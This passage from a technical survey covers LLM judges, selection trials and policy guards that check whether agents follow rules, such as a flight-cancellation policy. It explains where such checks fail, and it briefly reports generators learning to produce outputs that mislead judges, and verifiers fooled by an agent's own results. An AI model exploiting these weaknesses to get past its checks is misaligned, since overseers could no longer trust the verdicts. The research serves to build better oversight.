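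The second test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. This test is less convincing because an answer can fail both versions of the criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug meets neither "recommends the drug" nor "advises against the drug". Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times.

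The judge is several years older than current ones, so its error rates are weak evidence about theirs. The paired test is still a good way to check a judge for a particular policy. For each hard rule, a team can take a compliant plan, delete the step that the rule requires, and see whether the verdict changes. Plans B and A would be such a pair for the flown-legs check if they differed in nothing else. A judge that gives both plans in a pair the same verdict can't enforce that rule, even if its average score is high.

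### When better judgments don't give better results

More accurate verdicts don't always train better generators. Zhang and colleagues also used their judges' verdicts as rewards to train generators, then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the trained generators' answers. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, scores from 0 to 10 were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, yet the generators trained on scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. Scores distinguish between responses that would tie under yes-or-no verdicts, and this kind of training learns from differences between responses. Many of the gains were small, and some were within the variation between repeated runs.

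Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that, after training, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a reference model only slightly more often than judges that didn't. But the generators trained with the two kinds of judge performed very differently. They also found that a generator trained against a judge can learn to produce outputs that mislead it and other judges.

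Selection leaves the generator unchanged and affects only which response the system submits. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote up to 40 answers to each of 400 questions. A judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B, used the full rubric to give each answer one score from 0 to 100. The system submitted the top-scoring answer, and GPT-OSS-120B then graded it. The submitted answer scored higher than a single unselected one in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40.

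The judge that selected the answers used the same rubric as the final grader, and the generator did not have that rubric. The gains therefore show that a judge can find the answers that best match a known rubric, but not how much better those answers were in ways the rubric leaves out. If the rubric contained a mistake, both the judge and the grader would favor answers that matched the mistake.

A judge that selects plans should read the policy. But a trial that grades the chosen plans with the same rubric the judge used can't show whether that rubric omits a hard rule. Finding such an omission takes a separate check, such as having people label violations directly from the policy. The experiment also used only one format, an overall score with no critique, so it can't show which of the formats described above is best for selection.

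After one round of feedback from a judge, the generators' revised answers also scored higher on average in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Judging unfinished answers was less reliable. In beam search, the generator extends several partial answers and the judge decides which to keep. On science questions, this gave Llama-3.1-8B scores between 40.5 and 54.8, all below the 55.1 it got by writing one answer. On medical questions, the largest search raised its score from 52.2 to as much as 66.0. A judge that chooses well between complete plans may therefore choose poorly between possible next steps.

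### Order, length and authorship

Zheng and colleagues described three biases in 2023: judges favour responses in a certain position, longer responses, and responses they wrote themselves. Newer measurements show that all three vary widely between judges.

The **order** of two candidates can change a judge's verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that swapping the candidates changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts in earlier studies. They tested 21 judges in spring 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. On chatbot answers, one position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

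A judge that picks the first and second candidates equally often can still change its verdicts when their order is swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts after a swap, and 17% on a harder benchmark. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal the problem either. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias of all the judges, but it almost always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated unchanged.

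Order bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on chatbot answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries and found 908 comparisons in which the order affected the model's verdict. The model chose the second summary in 794 of them. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, but *Judging the Judges* found that this lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on the hard test. Judging each plan on its own avoids the problem, so order bias mainly affects systems that rank compliant plans by comparing them in pairs.

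**Length** has less influence than it once did, at least on average. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges, whereas studies of 2023-era models had attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to length. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with people, because a longer answer may actually be better. Judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, and people did so 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people vanished when the two responses were similar in length, but it reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

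The content of the extra words also matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges. Obvious filler lowered scores, but several judges rewarded elaboration that sounded authoritative and added nothing. Statistical correction helped those judges but did little for the nearly neutral ones. For plans, a simpler precaution is to reduce each candidate to its steps and its messages to the customer before a judge compares them.

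**Self-preference** is harder to measure, because the answers a judge scores highly as its own may actually be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points above those of other models, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Labels that named the author still biased the judges, so a system shouldn't tell its judge which model wrote a plan.

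Other controlled measurements disagree about what remains:

- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared responses of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 favoured others' and 3 were close to neutral.
- *M-GATE* (2026) compared each judge's score with the scores that two other judges gave the same response, and found a small effect, mostly in the Google judge.
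- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributed much of the apparent bias to uncertainty on hard questions. Controlling for this removed almost all of it on mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed significant self-preference on a multiple-choice test.

The result most relevant to policy compliance comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each generator's failure rate, *CAREBench* found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. This leniency would raise the false acceptance rate where false acceptances do the most harm. Using a judge from a different developer than the generator is a simple precaution.

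### Quoted evidence and calibration

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method meant to make verdicts more stable. A model converts the rubric into a checklist once, and the system reuses it unchanged. For each item, the judge decides whether the quality is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. A program checks that evidence against the text where it can. The last step is calibration, which adjusts a judge's output to match human labels. A formula fitted to 200 examples scored by people turns the checklist results into a final score.

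The tests covered essays, summaries and short descriptions, with four older models as judges. They measured agreement with human scores using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On one set of essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement rose from 0.46 when it simply gave a score to 0.71 with the full method. Calibrating the simple scores in the same way raised agreement only to 0.54, so calibration alone accounted for about a third of the gain. On summaries, the full method was not clearly better than a calibrated checklist.

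It is less certain that the quotations help. Removing them lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05 on the four datasets, and most of these drops were within the margin of error. Agreement also stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reworded or reordered the rubric, and a fixed checklist should help keep it stable.

Quotations may be more useful for hard rules than for essay scores. If a judge must quote the step that satisfies a rule to answer "met", it should reject Plan A, because no step checks for flown legs. The program confirms only that the quoted text exists, so the judge could still quote an irrelevant step. For prohibitions, the judge must instead quote the forbidden step to answer "not met", because it can't quote the absence of a step.

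Calibration also needs care when a method used for essays is applied to policies. RULERS adjusts its scores to match the distribution of human scores in the labelled sample. If 20% of the labelled plans broke a rule, this adjustment would tend to flag about 20% of new plans, even if a new generator broke the rule half the time. For compliance, it is better to use the labelled plans to choose a pass mark that keeps the false acceptance rate low, and to check that rate again whenever the generator changes.

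### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A system can also act only on clear verdicts and refer the rest to a person, but it needs a way to recognise which verdicts are doubtful. Asking the same question again is a poor test, since the judges with strong order bias or interference almost always gave the same verdict again. Changing the instructions is more informative. Zhang and colleagues gave judges strict, neutral and permissive versions of the same prompt and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. They used this to measure robustness and did not test whether referring the unstable cases to people would reduce errors.

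An invented example, in which 30% of plans comply as before, shows what such a rule could achieve. A strict prompt accepts 88% of compliant plans and 5% of violating ones. A permissive prompt accepts the same plans plus another 9% of the compliant ones and 12% of the violating ones. If the system runs only plans that both prompts accept, 12% of the plans it runs will be violations, compared with 20% for the judge in the earlier example. The prompts disagree on 11% of all plans, and about three-quarters of those are violations.

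A system with several candidates can drop the disputed plans instead of sending them all to a person to recover the compliant ones. It needs to ask a person only when no candidate passes both prompts, which happens on 24% of tasks with four independent candidates.

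## Trials of picking the best candidate

Researchers use selection trials to measure how much a system gains by letting a judge choose among candidates, which the judge's error rates don't show. They generate a fixed pool of candidates for each task, have several selectors each pick one candidate from every pool, and compare the picks with an answer key that the selectors never see. Every selector chooses from the same candidates, so differences in the results come from the selectors. In most trials, the answer key covers only whether the task was done correctly, not whether the agent followed any rules.

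### Random choice and perfect choice

Two reference points make the results easier to interpret. Random choice succeeds as often as the average candidate does. Perfect choice succeeds whenever the pool contains at least one good candidate, and no selector can do better on the same pools. A selector's result can then be expressed as the share of the gap between them that it closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{perfect} - \text{random}}$$

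A share of 0% is no better than chance, and a negative share is worse. A raw gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. Zhang and colleagues measured an average gain of 7.8 points with four candidates, which would be impressive if the best answer in each pool were 10 points above the average one, but modest if it were 40 points above.

The share can fall while the success rate rises. In the earlier example, where 30% of plans comply, the success formula gives 66.4% with four candidates and 77.9% with eight. The success rate under perfect choice rises faster, from 76.0% to 94.2%, so the share closed drops from 79% to 75%. The share also counts an abstention as a failure, just like carrying out a plan that violates policy. For hard rules, a trial should therefore also report the rate of submitted violations.

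Sometimes a simple fixed rule is a better baseline than random choice. *Reward Engine* (2026) tested agents that revise their work over several rounds. Always returning the revision closed 10% and 31% of the gap on two benchmarks of task performance. A selector that compared the candidates scored only 1.11 and 0.50 points higher than this rule, and both confidence intervals included zero.

### Rubrics written from the code

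*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reports a selection trial on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The models Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each wrote 16 candidate patches (sets of code changes) per problem. A patch succeeded if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests, so the results measure task success.

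Before any scoring, a separate agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project's repository, searched for the relevant files and read the surrounding code. It then wrote a rubric for that problem, giving each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The criteria fell into four groups:

- **File change:** the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- **Specification:** the patch does what the problem description asks.
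- **Integrity:** the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things on a large scale or make other sweeping changes.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs, without obvious errors.

GPT-5 judged whether a patch met each criterion, yes or no, using only the problem, the rubric and the patch. The system scored each patch by adding up the weights of the criteria it met, then submitted the patch with the highest score. The table compares this method with four others on the same patches. The shares are calculated from the reported success rates.

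| Selector | Qwen3-32B: solved | Share of gap | Qwen3-Coder: solved | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubric written from the repository | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
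| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The rubric performed best in both pools but left about two-fifths of the gap. Much of its advantage came from how the criteria were written. When the same model wrote them from the problem description alone, success fell by 4.0 points on the Qwen3-32B patches and 1.4 points on the Qwen3-Coder patches. On the Qwen3-Coder patches, success was about 54% with rubrics from the best models and 43% to 45% with rubrics from three open models. The choice of judge mattered less, with success ranging from 52.6% for GPT-5-mini to 55.0% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

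The integrity criteria, the closest thing in this trial to a policy, did little to separate good patches from bad ones. Patches that failed the hidden tests usually still scored well on integrity. They lost points mainly for unnecessary edits, missed requirements and runtime problems. A selector could therefore do well in this trial without catching any broken rules.

The scoring formula also lets a patch make up for breaking one rule by meeting other criteria. Claude's rubrics averaged just over 20 criteria. If a rubric has 20 criteria with an average weight of 2, a patch that breaks a must-have rule against weakening tests still gets 37 of 40 points, or 92.5%. Patches that passed the hidden tests typically scored between 85% and 100%, so this violation wouldn't stand out.

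### When the rubric is stricter than the tests

Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. To check whether these scores reflected real flaws, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine the rubric's judgments on 100 problems, with the hidden tests and the original human fix as references. GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric's objections to these patches as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. Of the 46% it classed as not useful, some required one particular fix, while others were redundant or conflicted with the specification.

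When the rubric and the tests agreed, GPT-5 classed 78% of the judgments as useful. GPT-5 also served as the judge, so its labels are weaker evidence than human labels would be. The 54% covers only cases where the rubric objected, so it doesn't show how often the rubric and the tests both missed a fault.

Another check suggests that the rubrics were somewhat too prescriptive. The original human fixes all pass the tests but averaged only 82% on Claude's rubrics, losing points mainly for where and how widely they edited the code. Such criteria can still help to rank patches, but a pass mark near 100% would reject many correct ones. A policy rubric that required Plan B's exact steps, rather than the conditions the policy sets, would likewise reject many compliant plans.

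### Finer scores

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores recorded runs in pairs. The judge averages all the possible scores on a 20-point scale, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, whereas most judges output only the most likely score. It repeats this eight times for each of three criteria, and a small tournament picks the winner.

On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the method raised task success from 83.1% to 86.5% with five runs per task. Always choosing the best run would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, with one run from each of three models, it raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%, which was 25% of the possible gain given a maximum of 84.4%. These shares are lower than those for the repository rubrics, but the pools were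 smaller and came from much stronger generators, so the trials don't show which method is better.

Averaging removes ties, which helps with ranking but can hide uncertainty. In one example, two runs both sped up a slow database query, but only one confirmed on the real database that the new query gave the same results. The other run failed the task. A judge using an ordinary five-point scale compared the runs 100 times. It preferred the correct run 12 times, tied 88 times, and never preferred the wrong one. The 20-point average preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The average is better for a soft criterion, but a tie can be more useful for a hard rule, because the system can treat it as a signal to check again before acting.

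### Certificates instead of scores

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, replaced the score with a certificate, which is a record of what the system checked, the evidence it found and the resulting verdict. Six model roles divide up the work:

1. An extractor lists the claims in a finished run and works out which claims depend on others. It does this before anyone checks them.
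2. A compiler turns the claims into required checks. For the final outcome, it sees the task and basic information about the starting state, but not the agent's account of its work. This prevents the agent from replacing the goal with an easier one.
3. A critic looks for ways in which the checks could pass a bad result or fail a good one.
4. For each check, one role proposes a procedure, another carries it out, and a third reviews the evidence.

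An ordinary program then combines the results, so no model can pass a candidate by itself. The five verdicts, from best to worst, are verified, supported (everything held, but some evidence was limited), partial (some checks were impossible and the rest held), unverified and refuted. A crash, a timeout or a failed review never counts as evidence for a candidate.

The system ranks candidates by verdict, then breaks ties. According to the paper's main text, it does this by counting violated optional conditions, but the appendix says it uses the share of required checks that the system verified. Each check is marked "must" or "should", so the method can already represent both hard rules and soft criteria. But it still returns a top candidate when every verdict is "unverified", so a team using it for policy compliance would have to add a rule for abstaining.

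Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, with a pool of five recorded runs for each task. Every run passed in 50 pools and none passed in three, so the choice mattered only in the other 36. They credited the certificates with 30 of these pools, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' scoring method when both used GPT-5.6 Luna. The scoring method had already achieved about 28 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the certificates lead its best published version by about two pools.

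The scoring rule also favours ties. A pool counted as a success if any of the top-ranked runs had passed, so a verifier that ranked all five runs equally would be credited with all 36 pools without distinguishing good runs from bad. A working system has to carry out one candidate, so if it broke ties at random, it would succeed on at most 30 pools on average.

The trial has no figure for random choice, but each of the 36 mixed pools has between one and four passing runs out of five, so random choice would succeed on somewhere between 7 and 29 of them. If half the runs passed, the certificates closed up to 67% of the gap between random and perfect choice, and the scoring method closed 33%. If three-fifths passed, the shares would be 58% and 17%.

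The six misses fall into three pairs. In two pools, the system verified a failing run because its checks relied on the agent's own results. In another two, it refuted the only passing run because it read a clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. A stronger model corrected some mistakes about evidence, but it still rejected a correct video-processing program because the program imported a standard module and the task named only three other libraries. Policies contain many clauses like that, and someone has to decide which to read literally. The certificates also showed that one program passed the benchmark's tests but broke a condition stated in the task.

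Certifying one run took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to generate it. The scoring method needed about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each. Certificates are therefore better suited to large or irreversible decisions than to cancelling a flight while the customer waits.

Whoever writes the checks for policy compliance must have the policy. *Veritas* (2026) gives an example from the airline tasks in τ²-Bench. The policy allowed a customer one free checked bag, and the agent correctly booked it. A coding agent that hadn't seen the policy wrote a verifier that required zero bags and therefore rejected the run. With access to a library of criteria from other tasks, the coding agent found a related baggage rule and wrote a verifier that accepted the run.

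### Choosing every action

The trials so far compare finished work. That is practical in a test environment, where every run can start from a fresh copy, but an agent on someone's own computer usually has only one copy. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested selection at each turn instead. The generator proposes several next actions, a second model picks one, and only that action runs. The generator sees the result before proposing new actions.

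The trials used 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, with two models generating candidate actions and two stronger models selecting among them. For Qwen3.6-35B, task success rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates per turn and 55.2% with eight. For the larger K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four, but only to 76.7% with eight. The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, but the method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens because it discarded most of the proposed actions.

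*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) directly compared action selection with whole-run selection. The table shows task success on TerminalBench-Lite, an easier set of terminal tasks, for generators with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the first four rows, the generator's own model does all the judging. In the last two, a model trained to imitate a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, chooses the actions.

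| Method | Runs needed | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Best of 3 whole runs | 3 | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% |
| Best of 8 actions at each turn | 1 | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| Both | 3 | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| Best of 8 actions, trained judge | 1 | 43.9% | 57.1% | 76.2% |
| Both, trained judge for actions | 3 | 46.9% | 66.3% | 80.6% |

With the two larger generators, untrained action selection did about as well as choosing among three whole runs, and combining both methods worked better than either alone. The smallest model chose so poorly among whole runs that it did worse than a single run. The middle generator succeeded in at least one of three runs on 69.4% of tasks, and whole-run selection closed only about a quarter of the gap between its single-run success rate and that figure.

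The quality of the judge mattered more than the number of candidates. When the 9-billion-parameter model chose from its own proposed actions, going from four candidates to eight raised success only from 49.3% to 51.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the smaller model's proposals instead, success was 64.6% with four candidates and 68.0% with eight. The 68.0% rate is almost as high as the rate from perfect choice among three whole runs, because a good choice at one turn also leads to better options at the next.

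Action selection can't use the same perfect-choice limit, because each choice changes the candidates that follow. It also can't undo an action that has already broken a rule. Whole-run selection lets a judge examine the complete order of events, but only after all the runs have finished, so an agent that cancels real bookings has to compare written plans or choose actions one by one.

Selecting for progress may even reduce compliance. Bhandari and colleagues told their selector to pick the action most likely to make correct, genuine progress. It favoured actions that edited files, installed software or ran tests, and it picked read-only actions less often than random choice would. The check for flown legs is also read-only. Unless the selector has the policy too, it may treat the check as a delay and select the cancellation first. Kang and colleagues also caution that their results concern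 task completion and don't establish that the chosen commands are safe.

### Scoring plans against constraints

*PlanGEN* (Parmar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied selection to written plans, which is closer to the choice between Plans A and B. One model extracts the constraints from the request, such as a budget or the hours when people are free. The generator writes several plans. A verification model then checks each plan against the constraints and outputs an explanation and a score from −100 to 100. In the best-of-N version, the system returns the plan with the highest score.

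The researchers tested this on NATURAL PLAN, a benchmark of scheduling and travel problems. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of calendar problems solved exactly rose from 48.9% for a single answer to 60.7%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 61.1% to 68.9%. Both models are now old. It is unknown how much of the gap between random and perfect choice the method closed, because the results don't include perfect choice and a single answer only roughly approximates random choice from the same pool.

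These numbers measure task success, which in scheduling depends heavily on satisfying constraints, since a meeting at a time when someone is busy is a wrong answer. The result is therefore better evidence for policy compliance than a gain in mathematics would be. However, the constraints came from the request itself, whereas a company's policy may prohibit something the customer explicitly asks for.

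The method has two weaknesses for hard rules. If the first model leaves out a constraint, the verification model may never check it. And because each plan gets a single score, a plan that breaks one constraint can make up for it elsewhere and still be selected. Although best-of-N selection brought gains in other tests, it lowered accuracy on GPQA's science questions from 60.1% to 56.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 48.0% to 40.4% with GPT-4o.

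### Trials that measure conduct

Few trials measure both whether the chosen candidate finished the task and how it behaved. The clearest example is *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a robotics study in which a robot arm pushed blocks and moved cups. Researchers recorded 60 pools of five physical runs each. One selector used only a model's reward scores. The other used the same scores but let a run replace the default only if it passed an audit.

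With the audit, the number of selected runs that completed the task rose from 45 to 47 of 60 (75.0% to 78.3%), and the number that completed it cleanly rose from 35 to 42 (58.3% to 70.0%). A clean run finished in a stable state without a collision, contact with the wrong object or an unnecessary recovery. Measuring completion alone would have missed most of the benefit. In one pool, both the default run and the run with the higher reward score completed the task, but the higher-scoring run hit an obstacle. The audit rejected that run, much as a filter would reject Plan A in favour of Plan B. However, the trial was small and applied physical standards of conduct, not a written policy.

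*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial with language model agents. The system first has a model write three to five safety constraints for the task. It then generates several candidate actions, combines the better ones and rewrites the worse ones. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate violates the constraints, the system stops, which makes it one of the few selection methods with a built-in way to abstain.

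With GPT-4 as the agent, the rate of unsafe behaviour on simulated tasks with tools fell from 22.2% to 7.0%, and the helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28. With Qwen2.5-72B, unsafe behaviour fell from 21.5% to 4.2% and helpfulness rose from 6.69 to 7.06. GPT-4 judged which behaviour was unsafe, and the constraints came from the agent's own model rather than an organisation.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from selection. The system rewrites its candidates, so selectors can't be compared on a fixed pool. In a separate test of the system's parts, GPT-4 behaved unsafely only 2.1% of the time when it wrote constraints but skipped the search through candidates. The two sets of results aren't fully consistent, since the complete system's rate of unsafe behavior with GPT-3.5 is 7.0% in one and 2.1% in the other. Still, stating the rules before the agent acts may account for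 much of the benefit.

Bhandari and colleagues also used a judge to check 360 runs on 36 hard tasks for bad behaviour. With four candidates per turn, K2-Horizon ignored instructions in about 8% of runs, down from 17%. For Qwen3.6, the rate fell from 36% to 20% with eight candidates. The rate also fell in the other two comparisons, but not by a statistically significant amount. The rate of risky actions did not change significantly for either generator, and K2-Horizon's baseline rate of 3% amounts to about one run. The judge was a version of one of the two selectors, so it may have favoured behaviour that selector tends to choose.

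Other work offers designs that a policy trial could borrow. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) pairs tasks that differ only in one fact relevant to the policy, such as whether someone has given approval. The agent can check before acting, act directly, or do nothing. The benchmark counts violations, safe completions and successes on permitted tasks separately, so an agent can't score well by always acting or by never acting. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) studies robots that choose among up to 13 candidate actions. It likewise counts a safe success only if the robot completes the task with no violations.

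The flight example shows why task completion and policy compliance need separate counts. Plans A, B and D all cancel the booking correctly, so a selector that chose among them at random would close 100% of the gap on completion. But it would pick a compliant plan only a third of the time. Choosing at random among all four plans would do so half the time, because Plan C is also compliant.

A trial of policy compliance would need people to check every candidate plan directly against the policy and label its violations. It should also keep the candidate pools in which no plan complies, because only those pools test whether a selector abstains when it should.

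## Turning written policy into rules a program can check

A judge can read a policy as written, but for a coded check, someone first has to restate each rule as a specification precise enough for a program to test. The check enforces the specification, so wherever the specification differs from the policy, the check repeats the same mistake on every plan.

### Three rules and what they need

The three hard rules for cancelling a flight need different kinds of information.

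The 24-hour limit is a test on a single call. The cancellation tool takes a booking number $r$ as its argument, so the check looks up when the customer made that booking and compares it with the current time:

$$\text{now} - \text{booked}(r) \le 24 \text{ hours}$$

The check for flown legs is an ordering condition. A call that looked up the legs of $r$ and found none flown must come before the call that cancels $r$. A program can test this only if it has a record of the earlier calls and their results.

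The confirmation rule depends on what the customer said. A program can easily check that the agent asked and the customer replied before the cancellation, but checking whether "fine, if there's no fee" counts as explicit confirmation is much harder.

The program checks a candidate plan before the customer has replied to anything, so it can only test whether the plan asks for confirmation and cancels only if the customer says yes.

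### What each form of specification can express

The simplest specification is ordinary code that runs before a tool does. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the policies of three agent benchmarks and found that such checks could enforce many of the requirements. Most of these requirements needed only a test on the arguments, a fixed data format or a built-in request for confirmation. The few others needed more advanced methods, but these were still simple, such as blocking every other tool until the user has logged in.

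A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. For a plan of at most $h$ steps, the ordering rule becomes

$$\bigwedge_{j=0}^{h-1}\Big(\text{cancel}_j \rightarrow \bigvee_{i<j}\text{check}_i\Big)$$

In words, if the plan cancels at step $j$, the check happens at some earlier step $i$. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to require that a warehouse agent check the inventory before assigning a picker. A solver can search all the cases at once, for example to see whether two rules ever contradict each other, while code checks only the case it runs on.

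Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so it needs no limit on the number of steps. The same rule is

$$(\neg\,\text{cancel})\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{check}$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ means that no cancellation happens until a check has, and that if no check ever happens, no cancellation does either. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, define the safety of a plan with a version of this logic for sequences that end. Temporal logic can also express duties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A guard on tool calls can't enforce a duty, because a call that the agent never makes doesn't trigger the guard. One weakness of the formula above is that it treats "cancel" and "check" as plain events. An agent could check one booking and cancel another without breaking it.

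Datalog, a rule language developed for databases, solves that problem with variables. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep a record of messages, tool calls and results, including which events may have influenced which others. Before each action, their system evaluates Datalog rules against this record. A rule for flown legs could look like this:

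`Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), not LegsChecked(r).`

One rule blocks action `a` if `a` cancels booking `r` and the record contains no check of the legs of `r`. Rules can also refer to themselves, so a program can use them to trace through a long chain of steps whether an email draws on a confidential file.

Datalog treats any fact missing from the record as false. In the rule above this is cautious, because a missing check blocks the cancellation. In other rules, a missing fact can prevent a block. One of Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules blocks a cancellation if the customer has given a certain kind of reason, the agent has retrieved the booking, and the booking isn't eligible. If the agent never retrieved the booking, this rule doesn't apply, and another rule has to block the call.

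Cedar is a language for access permissions that Amazon Web Services released as open source. It evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, which makes its rules easy to read and analyse. But Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), who translated agent policies into Cedar in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, list the order of actions among the things it doesn't handle well.

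| Form | 24-hour limit | Legs checked first | Customer confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code attached to a tool | Yes, with a lookup | Yes, if it receives the history | Needs an interpreter |
| Solver formula | Yes | Yes, up to a fixed number of steps | Needs an interpreter |
| Temporal logic | Only as a ready-made fact | Yes | Needs an interpreter |
| Datalog over an event record | Yes, with added functions | Yes, for the same booking | Needs an interpreter |
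| Cedar | Yes, if the request includes the time | Only if another program tracks it | Needs an interpreter |

All five can use the fact "the customer confirmed", but none can derive it from an ordinary sentence, so a person, a judge or a fixed procedure has to supply it.

### Compiling a policy into guard code

ToolGuard, a system that Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, turns a policy document into code attached to tools. A language model does most of the work before the agent is deployed:

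1. It lists the rules that apply to each tool, with the sentences that support them, and then looks for rules it missed.
2. It splits compound rules into parts and merges duplicates.
3. It sets aside any rule that a guard couldn't check before the call, and records why.
4. It writes example requests that comply with each rule and others that violate it. An expert can review the rules and examples at this point.
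5. It turns the examples into tests, writes the guard code, and revises the code until it passes the tests or runs out of attempts.

For the τ-bench airline policy, the cancellation tool's guard should check the 24-hour limit, its exceptions, and the customer's confirmation. A guard can use the call's arguments, the conversation so far, and read-only tools. When the agent is running, the guard either allows the call or returns an explanation of the violated rule.

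Zwerdling and colleagues tested the two halves of the process separately. GPT-4o, the best model overall at linking rules to tools, found 77% of the passages that people had linked to each tool, and 88% of the passages it selected were right. The researchers consider omissions the worse error, because an expert can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. Performance fell when they added irrelevant rules to the document, such as a long company manual would contain.

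They tested the code with 61 handwritten tests for the six tools that change records. GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% on average when based on a human list of rules, and 75% when based on GPT-4o's list. Guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, mainly because invented code stopped them from finishing. Newer models probably write better code, but a guard that fails a quarter of its tests isn't ready to enforce a hard rule without review.

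Mondl and colleagues' results show that tests of a translated policy need permitted cases as well as forbidden ones. They started with 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records, 23 of which an earlier team had coded by hand. One model translated the policy into Cedar. A program checked the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a judge compared its meaning with that of the original text.

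Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs and found that the Cedar rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They interpret this as a sign of broad coverage, but rules that forbade every change would have blocked all 358, and the experiment didn't measure whether the agent could still do permitted work. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. The identical counts suggest that the rules, which had no memory, couldn't check whether these steps had happened and so denied every change.

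### What a Lean proof covers

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote et al., 2026) generates a separate check for each rule. A model reads the policy, writes the code for each check and lists the tool calls that should trigger it. For example, an online shop may refund a cancelled order only to the original payment source. Before the agent cancels an order, the check compares the refund's destination with that source. It returns "true" or "false", or "unknown" if a value is missing.

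To rule out bugs in the code, they also built a version that uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. For each rule, the model writes a specification, a function that computes yes or no, and a proof that the two agree on every input:

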